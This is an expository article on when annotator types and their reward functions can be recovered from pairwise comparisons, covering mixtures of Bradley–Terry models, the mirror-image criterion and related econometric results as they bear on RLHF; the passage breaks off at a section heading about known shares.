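# When can annotator types and their rewards be recovered from pairwise comparisons? Identifiability of mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

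## What does it mean to recover annotator types from comparisons?

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is a statistical model of how people with different preferences compare items in pairs. It assumes that the population consists of a few annotator types and that everyone of a given type shares one reward function, which assigns each item a number for how much they value it. An analyst usually sees people's choices but not their types. Identifiability is the question of whether those choices are enough to determine the types, their shares of the population and their rewards. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators choose between a language model's responses, and developers fit a reward function to the choices and then train the model to produce responses with high reward.

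Suppose a prompt has three responses, where A is short, B is long and thorough, and C is vague. Sixty per cent of annotators want brevity, and give A a reward of ln 4 (about 1.39) and B and C a reward of 0. The other forty per cent want thoroughness, and give B a reward of ln 4 and A and C a reward of 0. A response's weight is the exponential of its reward, so an annotator's favourite has weight 4 and the other two have weight 1. An annotator shown two responses picks each with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of both weights. Someone who wants brevity therefore picks A over B with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5, and B over C with probability 1/2.

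| | Share | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity type | 60% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Thoroughness type | 40% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Pooled answers | 100% | 56% | 62% | 68% |

Each pooled figure is an average weighted by the types' shares. For A against B it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The bottom row looks like it came from people with mild opinions who broadly agree. A single reward function with 0.75 for A, 0.50 for B and 0 for C would produce 56.2%, 62.2% and 67.9%, even though nobody in this population has rewards close to those values. An analyst would need nearly 100,000 votes on each pair before the misfit between these percentages and the pooled figures reached two standard errors.

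### The Bradley–Terry model and its mixture

The rule that turned weights into probabilities above is the Bradley–Terry model. If r_i is the reward of item i, then

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

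The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two annotators can therefore give the same answers even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Statisticians choose the constant by convention, setting one item's reward to zero or making the rewards sum to zero. In a mixture, each type has its own arbitrary constant, so it is meaningless to ask whether the brevity type values A more than the thoroughness type does. We can ask which type has the larger gap between A and C, but a large gap may reflect strong feeling or just consistent answering, and the model does not separate the two.

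A further ambiguity depends on which pairs annotators compare. The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that somebody compares. If the graph splits into two unconnected pieces, adding a constant to all the rewards in one piece changes no observable probability. Cattelan gives the example of two beverage studies, which an analyst can combine only if at least one drink appears in both. Fang and colleagues note that, for a single type, a connected graph and a convention for fixing the additive constant are enough to make the rewards unique.

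RLHF data rarely satisfy the condition literally, because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves the graph with at least one separate piece per prompt. A reward model joins the pieces by assumption, because it computes rewards from features that many prompts and responses share. Even then, *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that rewards are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

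The mixture adds one step. First draw a type k according to the shares π_1, …, π_K, then draw an answer from that type's Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = π_1 σ(r_i^(1) − r_j^(1)) + … + π_K σ(r_i^(K) − r_j^(K)).

K is the number of types, and the superscript indicates which type the rewards belong to. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### Identifiability

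A second population compares the same three responses. Forty per cent of its annotators give A, B and C the weights 4, 4 and 1. They dislike vagueness and do not care about length. The other sixty per cent have weights 1.5, 1 and 1, so they slightly prefer A and are indifferent between B and C. Pooling gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56 for A over B, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 for B over C, and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68 for A over C.

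These pooled figures are exactly the same as the first population's, even though four in ten annotators in that population strongly preferred B to A and no type in this one prefers B to A at all. The comparison graph is connected, and even complete, but we still could not tell the two populations apart from a billion single votes.

A model's parameters are identifiable when no other parameter values give the same probabilities for everything the record contains. This definition concerns exact probabilities, not samples. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, ask whether one could in principle recover the parameters from hypothetical exact knowledge of the distribution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, describe the same assumption as access to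 infinite samples. Estimation, which means getting close to the right values from finite data, is a separate problem. Identifiability comes first because no estimator can converge on the right values if the exact probabilities don't determine them. Even when they do, estimation can still be hard. In the opening example, the 100,000 votes per pair would only show that one reward function is not enough, not which types are there.

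Counting unknowns suggests why the example fails. Two types and three items involve five unknowns (two free rewards for each type, and one share), but the pooled record supplies only three numbers. Even when there are at least as many numbers as unknowns, recovery isn't guaranteed. Allman and colleagues recall a case due to Leo Goodman, with three hidden classes of people who each answer four yes-or-no questions. The model has 14 parameters and the possible distributions of answers form a 15-dimensional space, but the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so in general infinitely many parameter values lead to the same distribution.

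Renumbering the types creates a harmless kind of non-uniqueness. If the brevity type becomes number 2 and the thoroughness type number 1, and their shares are swapped to match, every probability stays the same. Statisticians call this label swapping. K types can be numbered in K! ways that all describe the same population, so "unique" in this field means unique apart from the order of the types. Allman and colleagues take the number of types as known throughout, and their method depends on it.

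Strict identifiability requires uniqueness at every permitted parameter value. Generic identifiability allows exceptions if they have zero volume in the parameter space, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has zero area. The weaker notion exists because the strict one excludes models that are useful in practice. Allman and colleagues mention mixtures for many yes-or-no variables, which microbiologists have used to identify bacteria even though these models are not strictly identifiable. Bradley–Terry mixtures are not strictly identifiable either, because two equally large types with opposite rewards produce a 50% split on every pair, no matter how strong their preferences are.

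Allman and colleagues hold that generic identifiability is generally enough for data analysis, since a data set has probability one of coming from an identifiable distribution. This reasoning treats the parameters as if they were drawn from a smooth distribution. But camps of annotators may mirror each other for a reason, for instance because both formed around the same dispute. A population can also lie close to an exception, in which case its types are identifiable in theory but very hard to estimate.

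### What there is to recover

"Recovering the types" can refer to three different targets, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Recovering annotator types usually means recovering each type's reward function and its share of the population, both of which the mixture formula describes. Some researchers try to recover only a summary of these. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) aim to rank items by their average reward across users and tasks, without assuming anything about how one user's rewards relate to another's.

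Even an analyst who knows the population exactly cannot be certain which type a particular annotator belongs to. Suppose an annotator from the first population picks B over A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this person wants thoroughness is 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.44, or about 73%. Had the annotator picked A, the probability of the brevity type would be 86%. More answers from the same person reduce the doubt, but no finite number removes it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) computes these probabilities for every annotator and uses them as weights when training a separate language model for each type.

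The most demanding target is the exact reward function of one annotator. If the types are exact, this target adds nothing, because an annotator's type determines their rewards. But Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, with types as an approximation. In that case, the exact reward function has to be recovered from the annotator's own answers. Chidambaram and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the reward is β·ψ, where ψ is a list of known features of the prompt and response, and β, the preference vector, describes how much this annotator cares about each feature. Comparisons determine β once they cover every direction in the space of features, so the number of different pairs must grow with the number of features. The language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human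 Feedback*. The argument also assumes that the exact probability of the annotator's choice on each pair is known, and a single answer per pair is not enough to determine it.

### What the record contains

The two populations above are indistinguishable only when the data consist of anonymous single comparisons, where each annotator answers once or the analyst cannot tell which answers came from the same person. This includes a data set in which everyone answered fifty questions but nobody kept the annotator identifiers.

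Suppose instead that each annotator answers once by picking a favourite from all three responses. The multinomial logit model extends Bradley–Terry to this case, where the probability of choosing each item is proportional to its weight. In the first population, both types give C a weight of 1 out of a total of 6, so 16.7% of annotators choose it. In the second, one type chooses C with probability 1/9 and the other with probability 1/3.5, so 21.6% choose it overall. Adding a third item therefore distinguishes these two populations, which is impossible with one pairwise vote per annotator, no matter how many annotators vote. This does not prove that a third item would distinguish every pair of populations.

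Linked comparisons are answers that the analyst knows came from the same annotator. In both populations, two different annotators comparing A with B disagree 49.3% of the time. If one annotator answers the question twice, and the two answers are independent given the annotator's type, they differ 32% of the time in the first population and 48.8% in the second. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the disagreement rate between annotators exceeds the rate within annotators by half the variance, across annotators, of their average answer. The gap therefore comes only from persistent differences between annotators, not from randomness in each annotator's answers.

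Readers can easily mistake a theorem about one kind of record for a theorem about another. Zhang and colleagues review earlier work on mixtures of ranking models and find that much of it assumes several comparisons from the same type of annotator. This is true even of work on full rankings, since one person's ranking of n items provides n − 1 comparisons from that person.

### Where the question comes from

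Economists arrived at this mixture model by studying consumer choice. In the plain multinomial logit model, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, so a new bus line would take the same proportion of passengers from cars as from an identical existing bus line. Mixed logit avoids this by letting tastes vary from person to person. McFadden and Train (2000) credit the model to two 1980 papers, one by Boyd and Mellman and one by Cardell and Dunbar, which Train describes as models of automobile demand. *MixDPO* (2026) applies mixed logit to language model alignment. When tastes vary over a few discrete classes instead of continuously, economists call the model a latent class model (*An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation*, 2021), which is the mixture defined above.

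Psychometricians also studied latent classes, which are hidden groups of respondents behind a table of answers. Joseph Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables, on which Allman and colleagues base their results, grew out of that field. Cattelan notes that analysts of paired comparisons can identify latent classes of consumers who differ in the worth they give to products and in how they use the answer scale. Ranking theorists studied the case where the data contain only unlinked pairs. Whether such data generically identify a mixture of even two types remained open until Zhang and colleagues settled it in 2022.

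RLHF has this problem because its usual pipeline doesn't take into account which annotator made each comparison. In the standard form described by Liu and colleagues, each record consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the developer chooses the reward function that makes all the records together most likely. Direct preference optimization, a later method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also assumes that all annotators share one reward, as Chidambaram and colleagues point out. Applied to the population at the start, either method would push the language model towards A, even though forty per cent of annotators would choose B over A four times out of five.

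## What do the data reveal when each annotator gives a single comparison?

Chidambaram and colleagues show in a lemma that, in the linear reward model β·ψ, one pairwise choice per annotator does not identify how the preference vector β is distributed across the population, even with infinitely many annotators. The lemma relies on the fact that the combined choices of two equally large, opposite types split 50–50.

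The proof is short. Let d be the features of the first response minus those of the second, so that an annotator picks the first response with probability σ(β·d). Suppose half the population has the vector β and the other half has −β. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the pooled share choosing the first response is

½σ(β·d) + ½σ(−β·d) = ½σ(β·d) + ½(1 − σ(β·d)) = ½.

The choice probability does not depend on the vector β. For every prompt and every pair of responses, each response is chosen with probability 50%, whether the two camps disagree mildly, disagree strongly, or all annotators are indifferent.

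Zhang and colleagues present an example that looks different because it has no features and uses weights instead of rewards. They credit it to Oh and Shah and to Chierichetti and colleagues. There are at least three items, and t is a positive number other than 1. In the first population, half the annotators give items 1 and 2 weight t, the other half give both items weight 1/t, and everyone gives the remaining items weight 1. In the second, half the annotators give item 1 weight t and item 2 weight 1/t, the other half do the reverse, and the remaining items again have weight 1. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, although their annotators have different preferences. When t = 4, for example, everyone in the first population is indifferent between items 1 and 2, while in the second, half the annotators pick item 1 over item 2 about 94% of the time and the other half do so about 6% of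 the time.

This is the lemma again, because rewards are the logarithms of weights and ln(1/t) = −ln t, so in each population the second half's rewards are the negatives of the first half's. A table of item rewards is also a linear reward model in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, and β is the list of the items' rewards.

Both counterexamples require the population to split into two exactly equal halves. Zhang and colleagues regard such cases as pathological, and an exact tie would indeed be a coincidence. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) instead treats the lemma as a general prohibition: "Rankings over three or more responses are necessary for identification." The lemma does not establish this, because it shows only that one population cannot be recovered. Whether others can be, and whether a 70–30 split is any better than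 a 50–50 one, can be determined by examining exactly what cancels.

### What cancels

The argument from here through the mirror-image criterion is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem about Bradley–Terry mixtures. Economists have proved closely related results for a different model of choice, and those results are discussed afterwards.

Let h(x) = σ(x) − ½. This function is odd, meaning that h(−x) = −h(x). For any population, the pooled share choosing the first response, minus ½, is the average of h(β·d) over annotators. Now take any vector β, and suppose that a share p of the population has it and a share q has its opposite. Together these annotators contribute

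p·h(β·d) + q·h(−β·d) = (p − q)·h(β·d).

The pooled answers depend on p and q only through the difference p − q. We can therefore add or remove equal numbers of annotators on both sides without changing any probability, as long as we adjust the number of indifferent annotators to keep the overall number fixed. Indifferent annotators have β = 0 and contribute h(0) = 0.

The distribution of β can be split into an odd part, half the difference between the share at β and the share at −β, and an even part, half their sum. Anonymous single comparisons depend only on the odd part.

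Take a pair of responses for which 70% of annotators have a reward gap of +2 in favour of the first response and 30% have a gap of −2. Since σ(2) is about 0.881, the first response wins 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 65.2% of the votes. If instead 40% have a gap of +2 and the other 60% are indifferent, it wins 0.4 × 0.881 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 65.2%. Other populations give the same figure:

| Population (reward gap) | Votes for first response | Annotators who prefer the second | Average gap | Variance of gap |
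|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at +2, 30% at −2 | 65.2% | 30% | 0.8 | 3.36 |
| 55% at +2, 15% at −2, 30% at 0 | 65.2% | 15% | 0.8 | 2.16 |
| 40% at +2, 60% at 0 | 65.2% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 40% at +2, 30% at +5, 30% at −5 | 65.2% | 30% | 0.8 | 15.96 |

Comparing other pairs does not distinguish the four populations. If a second pair differs twice as much in the same features, every reward gap doubles, and all four populations give 69.3%. As the gaps grow further, all four approach 70%. In the third population, only 40% of annotators are on the majority side and the rest are indifferent and choose at random, so the 70% limit does not show that 70% of annotators are on one side. Knowing that there are two types is not enough to identify the population either, because the first and third both have two.

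The four populations have the same surplus of 40% of annotators with a gap of +2, so they have the same average gap, but they differ in how divided annotators are. The share who would prefer the second response could be anything from zero to 30%, and the variance of the gap is at least 0.96 but has no upper limit. This ambiguity is a problem for anyone who collects preference data to measure disagreement.

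### Recovering the odd part

The odd part is the most that single comparisons could determine. Whether they determine all of it depends on how much the features vary. Choose a direction v in the space of features, and look at pairs whose features differ by a multiple s of v. Expanding h in powers of s gives

pooled share − ½ = m₁s/4 − m₃s³/48 + m₅s⁵/480 − …,

where m₁ is the average of β·v over annotators, m₃ the average of its cube, and so on. Statisticians call these averages moments. Only odd powers appear, and none of their coefficients is zero, so the exact probabilities near s = 0 fix every odd moment. (Where the series fails to converge, the derivatives at s = 0 do the same job, provided the moments are finite.) Repeating this for all directions gives all the odd moments of the whole vector β.

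If β·v equals the gaps in the table, then m₁ = 0.8, m₃ = 3.2 and m₅ = 12.8 in every row. An analyst who knew that the surplus consisted of a single type could divide m₃ by m₁ to get 4, the square of that type's gap. The gap is therefore 2, and dividing m₁ by 2 gives the type's share, 40%. The second moment ranges from 1.6 to 16.6 across the rows, but it does not appear in the formula.

The last step is to show that two populations F and G with the same odd moments also have the same odd part. We form one mixture from equal amounts of F and the mirror image of G, in which every β becomes −β, and another from equal amounts of G and the mirror image of F. In both mixtures the odd moments cancel to zero. The even moments of both are the averages of those of F and G, since taking a mirror image does not change even moments. The two mixtures therefore agree in all their moments. If moments determine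 these distributions, the mixtures are the same, and rearranging the equality shows that F and G have the same odd part.

Three conditions lie behind this argument.

- The feature differences must fill some region around zero, however small, so that there is a curve to expand.
- The distribution of β must not have very heavy tails. It is enough that they fall off at least exponentially, which holds for any finite number of types and for normal distributions.
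- Annotators' preferences must be independent of which pairs they see, which random assignment ensures.

Chidambaram and colleagues impose very similar conditions in their theorem about choices among three responses. The tail condition excludes some familiar distributions. Gaillac and Gautier (2021), in *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models*, list the lognormal and Student's t among those that fail the usual tests for being uniquely determined by their moments.

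The condition on features matters most in practice. Three pairs of responses were too few to determine the brevity and thoroughness types, even though the types were not opposites. A short list of pairs can be enough only if the analyst restricts the number of types. For example, Zhang and colleagues show that five items generically identify two types.

Even with rich features, the expansion argument assumes exact probabilities and would work poorly on real votes, because noisy percentages are too imprecise to estimate, say, the fifth derivative of a curve. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, prove that in their related model the map from choice probabilities back to the distribution is not continuous, so a tiny error in the probabilities can produce a large error in the distribution.

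### The mirror-image criterion

We say that a population overlaps its mirror image if it contains some annotators with β and some with −β, or if it contains indifferent annotators, who are their own mirror images. Under the three conditions above, single comparisons uniquely determine a population if and only if it does not overlap its mirror image.

The proof for a finite number of types is a matter of bookkeeping.

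1. Sort the types into opposite pairs, with a share p at β and a share q at −β, where q may be zero. Let z be the share of indifferent annotators. All these shares add up to 1.
2. The comparisons fix p − q for every pair. Add up the sizes of these differences and call the total N, the net share. Within a pair, the difference falls short of p + q by twice the smaller share. So N equals 1 minus z minus twice the sum of the smaller shares. It equals 1 if there is no overlap and is less than 1 otherwise.
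3. Suppose there is no overlap, so N = 1. Any other population that gives the same probabilities has the same differences and therefore also has N = 1. It too has no indifferent annotators and nobody on the smaller side of any pair. Its share on the larger side then equals the known difference, which makes it the same population.
4. Suppose there is overlap. Set aside the indifferent annotators and, from each pair, equal numbers from both sides. They form a balanced group with total share 1 − N, which adds nothing to the odd part. Replace it with a different balanced group of the same size, for instance one that is wholly indifferent, or one split equally between some vector and its negative. No probability changes, but the population does.

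The same steps work for a continuous distribution of preferences, with densities in place of shares. Step 4 requires none of the three conditions, so overlap prevents recovery however rich the features are.

When two opposite types are unequal in size, less of the population is undetermined, but some of it still is. A 51–49 split has N = 0.02 and leaves 98% of the population undetermined. The undetermined part is 60% at 70–30 and 2% at 99–1. N depends only on quantities that the comparisons determine, so an analyst with exact probabilities could compute N and the size of the undetermined part.

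The criterion also shows that the survey's prohibition is too broad. Suppose half the annotators have β·v = 2 and the other half have β·v = −1. The two halves prefer opposite responses, but with different strengths, so the population does not overlap its mirror image. The pooled share for the first response is 57.5% at s = 1, 55.1% at s = 2 and 50.9% at s = 4. A single type cannot produce a curve that rises and then falls back towards 50%, because its curve would keep rising. Under the three conditions, only this population produces this curve. If the second half had −2 instead of −1, the curve would be flat at 50%, and populations close to that case have nearly flat curves.

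In an experiment where the overlap is large, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with one of three personalities, each a list of weights on five personality traits. Each user chose once between two phrases describing behaviour. The first personality, held by 30% of users, was (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5). The second, held by another 30%, was its negative, and the third, held by the remaining 40%, was (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). By the argument above, the first two cancel, so the votes have the same probabilities as votes from a population in which 40% have the third personality and everyone else is indifferent.

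The researchers then used these choices to train one language model for each type their algorithm inferred, and scored each personality with the model that suited it best. These models predicted the choices of the two opposite personalities with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, and those of the third with 65.1%. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%, while a single model trained on everyone's choices reached 53.2%, 51.2% and 66.6%. Inferring types therefore barely improved on the single model, as one would expect if the votes carried information only about the third personality.

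### Why a normal distribution seems to escape

Many analysts assume a continuous distribution of preferences rather than a few discrete types. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the mixed logit model with normally distributed β as the standard model in the economics literature on varied preferences. A normal distribution with variance in every direction has positive density everywhere, so it always overlaps its mirror image.

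If there is a single feature and its weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 across annotators, then 15.9% of annotators have a negative weight and want less of the feature. The overlap is twice that, or 31.7%. The same data could come from a population in which 31.7% of annotators are indifferent and the rest want more of the feature. If the mean is two standard deviations from zero, the overlap falls to about 4.6%. If the mean is zero, the overlap is 100% and every pair splits 50–50.

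Software that fits a normal mixed logit to such data will still report a variance, because the assumed shape ties the variance to the odd moments. A normal distribution with mean μ and variance s² has m₁ = μ and m₃ = μ³ + 3μs², so the first and third moments determine s² unless μ is zero. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) notes that means and covariances characterise a normal distribution, so an analyst who assumes normality needs to know only those. It also notes that parameters may be identified within the lognormal class, even though other distributions share the lognormal's moments.

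The assumed shape of the distribution can determine the variance estimate even when the data do not. The populations in the table all have m₁ = 0.8 and m₃ = 3.2. A normal distribution matched to those two moments has a variance of 1.12, whichever row is true, while the actual variances range from 0.96 to 15.96. In this case exact probabilities would reveal the error, because the normal distribution implies a fifth moment of about 21.1 and the table's populations have 12.8. But if the fitted normal distribution matches every probability, no further single comparisons can distinguish it from the alternative with the indifferent annotators.

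*The Sign Estimator* makes a weaker assumption than normality, that individual rewards are distributed symmetrically about their mean. If that mean is not zero, this assumption is also enough to recover the whole distribution from its odd part. Let μ be the mean of β, which is known because it is the first odd moment. The Fourier transform of the odd part equals i·sin(μ·t) times the transform of the distribution of β − μ. Dividing by i·sin(μ·t) gives the transform for β − μ wherever the sine is not zero, and continuity determines it everywhere else.

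Symmetry about the mean is hard to defend with evidence, though, because asymmetric distributions fit the comparisons equally well. Gaillac and Gautier warn that assumptions about the form of the distribution can "seriously drive the results", and add that economic theory rarely justifies such assumptions.

### The half-space condition in economics

Economists encountered the same problem three decades before the lemma about language models. Ichimura and Thompson (1993), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, studied people who each make one yes-or-no choice. A person says yes when x·β is at least zero, where x lists observed characteristics and β varies from person to person. The first entry of x is always 1, so the first entry of β acts as random noise, which need not be logistic. Multiplying β by a positive number changes no choice, so at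 best the data determine the direction of β, which can be represented as a point on a sphere.

Ichimura and Thompson proved that choices do not identify the density of these directions if it stays above some positive number over the entire sphere. Their proof adds to the density a small function that takes equal values at opposite points and integrates to zero over every hemisphere. The result is still a valid density, and every choice probability stays the same. Gautier and Kitamura later described the problem in terms of the odd and even parts of the density. The probability of a yes is the share of the population whose directions lie in one hemisphere, and the even part contributes only a constant to that share.

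*Maximum likelihood estimation of a binary choice model with random coefficients* (1998), the published version of the first paper, shows that choices do identify the distribution of directions if all the directions lie within some half of the sphere. This means there is a combination of characteristics that everybody values positively. Gautier and Kitamura think this condition is reasonable in many economic applications, because the sign of a coefficient, such as the one on price, is often known. The analyst does not need to know which half contains the directions. Under this condition, they obtain the density by doubling its odd part where that part is positive and setting the density to zero elsewhere.

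The half-space condition works because it puts everyone's β on one side of a plane through the origin and everyone's −β on the other, so the two sets cannot overlap. By the mirror-image criterion, the condition therefore also guarantees recovery in the linear Bradley–Terry model if the features vary enough.

The half-space condition is stronger than necessary, however. Suppose three types of annotator care about brevity and formality. The first has β = (2, 0) and wants only brevity. The second has (−1, 1) and wants long, formal answers, and the third has (−1, −1) and wants long, casual ones. No type is the opposite of another, so this population satisfies the mirror-image criterion. But it fails the half-space condition, because the three vectors add up to zero. If a half-space contained all three, their inner products with its normal vector would be three positive numbers that sum to zero,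 which is impossible.

Economists have also noticed that the half-space condition is stronger than necessary. Gautier and Le Pennec (2011), in *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model*, replace it with the requirement that the density be zero at x or at −x for almost every direction x, which is the no-overlap condition stated for densities. They show that this is sufficient for identification in the threshold model, and Gaillac and Gautier also call the half-space condition sufficient but unnecessary. The published sufficiency result therefore applies to continuous distributions in the threshold model, and Ichimura and Thompson's theorem covers an important case in which identification fails. The "exactly when" statement for Bradley–Terry annotators, including discrete types and indifferent people, is derived here.

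The two models also differ in which populations are identifiable. Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise with a known scale, so comparisons reveal the strength of a preference as well as its direction. This makes the population with weights of 2 and −1 identifiable. In the threshold model, where the noise could have any distribution, those two types point in opposite directions and overlap once the noise is included.

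Knowing the noise distribution also reduces how much the features must vary. Ichimura and Thompson require characteristics that range over the whole space, which they acknowledge rules out discrete and bounded variables. The Bradley–Terry argument needs features that cover only a small region around zero. Gaillac and Gautier describe a similar trade-off, in which stronger restrictions on the distribution of coefficients make up for characteristics that vary less. This weaker requirement is enough for Bradley–Terry only if the logistic curve is correct, and human choices may not follow it exactly.

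For annotators of language models, the characteristic most like a price may be factual accuracy, since most people would choose the response with fewer errors if everything else were equal. The half-space condition requires this of every annotator. It can be checked because, as Gautier and Le Pennec point out, it implies that everyone chooses the same option for some difference in characteristics, or in the limit as the difference grows. If votes for the more accurate response levelled off at 95% however bad the errors in the other one became, the condition would fail for accuracy. With only one vote per person, we couldn't tell whether 5% of annotators prefer errors or 10% pay no attention and click at random.

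## When can a few types be recovered from single comparisons after all?

The mirror-image criterion allows any number of types, but it needs responses whose features vary freely. Often an analyst instead has a fixed list of items and a population that two or three types might describe. In this tabular case, every type has a separate reward for every item, no features link the items, and the only evidence is one pooled percentage per pair. Three items are too few to recover two types from this evidence, but five are enough for almost every population.

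### Counting unknowns

A list of n items has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and anonymous single comparisons supply one probability for each. On the other side of the ledger, each of the K types has n − 1 free rewards, because one reward per type can be set to zero. The shares add up to 1, so K − 1 of them are free. That makes K(n−1) + (K−1) = Kn − 1 unknowns, and recovery requires

n(n−1)/2 ≥ Kn − 1, which is the same as n² − (2K+1)n + 2 ≥ 0.

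At n = 2K the left side of the second inequality equals 2 − 2K, which is negative when there are two or more types. At n = 2K + 1 it equals 2. Recovering K types therefore requires at least 2K + 1 items, and with exactly that many there is one more probability than there are unknowns.

| Types | Items | Observable probabilities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 17 |
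| 3 | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 28 | 31 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 35 |

With fewer items than the minimum, the types can almost never be recovered. A two-type population on four items has seven free parameters, but its table of percentages has only six entries. A smooth map from seven dimensions to six must collapse at least one dimension, so almost every such population belongs to a continuous family whose members all produce the same six percentages.

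The count assumes that annotators compare every pair. If they compare only m pairs, the requirement becomes m ≥ Kn − 1. For two types and five items, they can skip at most one of the ten pairs. On a long list, each item must be compared with about 2K others on average. A prompt with only two responses gives a single number, which is too little for two types unless its rewards are tied to those of other prompts.

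Having at least as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee recovery. Some equations may be redundant, as in Goodman's example with three hidden classes, where the set of possible tables has fewer dimensions than a count of equations and unknowns predicts. The equations are also nonlinear, so they can have several solutions even when their number matches the number of unknowns.

Adding an item to a list whose weights are already known shows the second problem. Suppose an analyst knows that the shares are 60% and 40%, and that both types give item 1 a weight of 1 and item 2 a weight of 4. A new item has two unknown weights, one per type, and comparing it with items 1 and 2 gives two equations. Suppose item 1 beats the new item 56.0% of the time and item 2 beats it 76.5% of the time. Weights of 0.25 for the larger type and 4 for the smaller one fit these figures, but so do weights of about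 2.54 and 0.025. With the first pair of weights, the majority prefers item 1 to the new item and the minority prefers the new item. With the second pair, these preferences are reversed.

### Two types on five items

Zhang and colleagues proved that for two types, the minimum number of items from the parameter count is also enough. With five or more items and unknown shares, the equations for the pooled probabilities have exactly two solutions, except on a set of parameters with volume zero. These are the true population and the same population with its types renumbered. The theorem counts all complex solutions, though an analyst needs only those with real, positive weights.

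Earlier proofs for related models turned the problem into linear algebra, for instance by decomposing a three-way table of linked answers. Anonymous single comparisons do not provide such a table. Zhang and colleagues worked with the polynomial equations directly.

Let x_i and y_i be the unknown weights of item i for the two types, p the unknown share of the first type, and η_ij the known probability that i beats j. Each pair gives the equation

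p·x_i/(x_i + x_j) + (1 − p)·y_i/(y_i + y_j) = η_ij.

Multiplying by (x_i + x_j)(y_i + y_j) turns this into a polynomial equation, but may also add false solutions in which one of the sums is zero. To exclude them, the proof adds equations such as t·(x_2 + x_3) = 1, where t is a new unknown, which cannot hold if x_2 + x_3 = 0. For five items, three of these extra equations are enough.

The proof must then show that almost every population has exactly two solutions. There are always at least two, because the true population and its renumbered copy both solve the equations. The upper limit relies on a fact from algebraic geometry. As the parameters of a polynomial system vary, the number of solutions (counted with multiplicity) is the same almost everywhere, and at special parameter values it can normally only be larger. Finding a single population with exactly two solutions would therefore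 show that almost all populations have at most two.

However, solutions can go to infinity. Zhang and colleagues give the example (1 − tx)x = 0. When t = 0, the only solution is x = 0, but for any other t there is a second solution at x = 1/t. Someone who tested only t = 0 would wrongly conclude that one solution is typical.

A Gröbner basis helps to avoid such test points. It is a rewritten form of a polynomial system, roughly like the row-reduced form of a linear system. For the system x₁x₂ = 2 and t·x₁x₂ + x₁ = 1, another of the paper's examples, the Gröbner basis consists of x₁ + (2t − 1) and (2t − 1)x₂ + 2, so x₁ = 1 − 2t and x₂ = 2/(1 − 2t). The coefficient 2t − 1 vanishes at t = ½, and x₂ grows without bound as t approaches that value. In general, a test point is safe if none of the coefficients in the basis vanishes there.

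One test with five items used a population in which 30% of annotators give the items weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other 70% give them weights 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. A computation in the algebra system Magma gave a solution set of dimension zero and degree two, which means there are exactly two solutions.

The Gröbner basis step of the published computation should be run again. In the appendix's code, the last term of every pair equation has a minus sign where the equation itself has a plus, so the printed list of unsafe parameter values belongs to a slightly different system. This is unlikely to overturn the theorem, because the proof would break only if the test population lay on one of the unsafe surfaces in a corrected list, and those surfaces have no volume.

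Longer lists follow by induction. Suppose the weights for the first n − 1 items and the share are known, and write a_i and b_i for the two types' weights. If the new item has weights x and y, comparing it with item i gives

η·xy + (η − 1 + p)·b_i·x + (η − p)·a_i·y = (1 − η)·a_i·b_i,

where η is the probability that item i beats the new one. This equation is linear in the three quantities xy, x and y. Three comparisons therefore determine x and y, except when the three equations happen to be dependent. The third comparison is what the example with weights 0.25 and 4 lacked.

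The induction also shows that annotators don't need to compare every pair. After the 10 pairs among the first five items, each new item needs to be compared with only three earlier ones, so 10 + 3(n − 5) = 3n − 5 pairs are enough for almost every two-type population. For 100 items, that is 295 of the 4,950 pairs. By the counting bound, recovery is impossible with fewer than 199.

### When the shares are known

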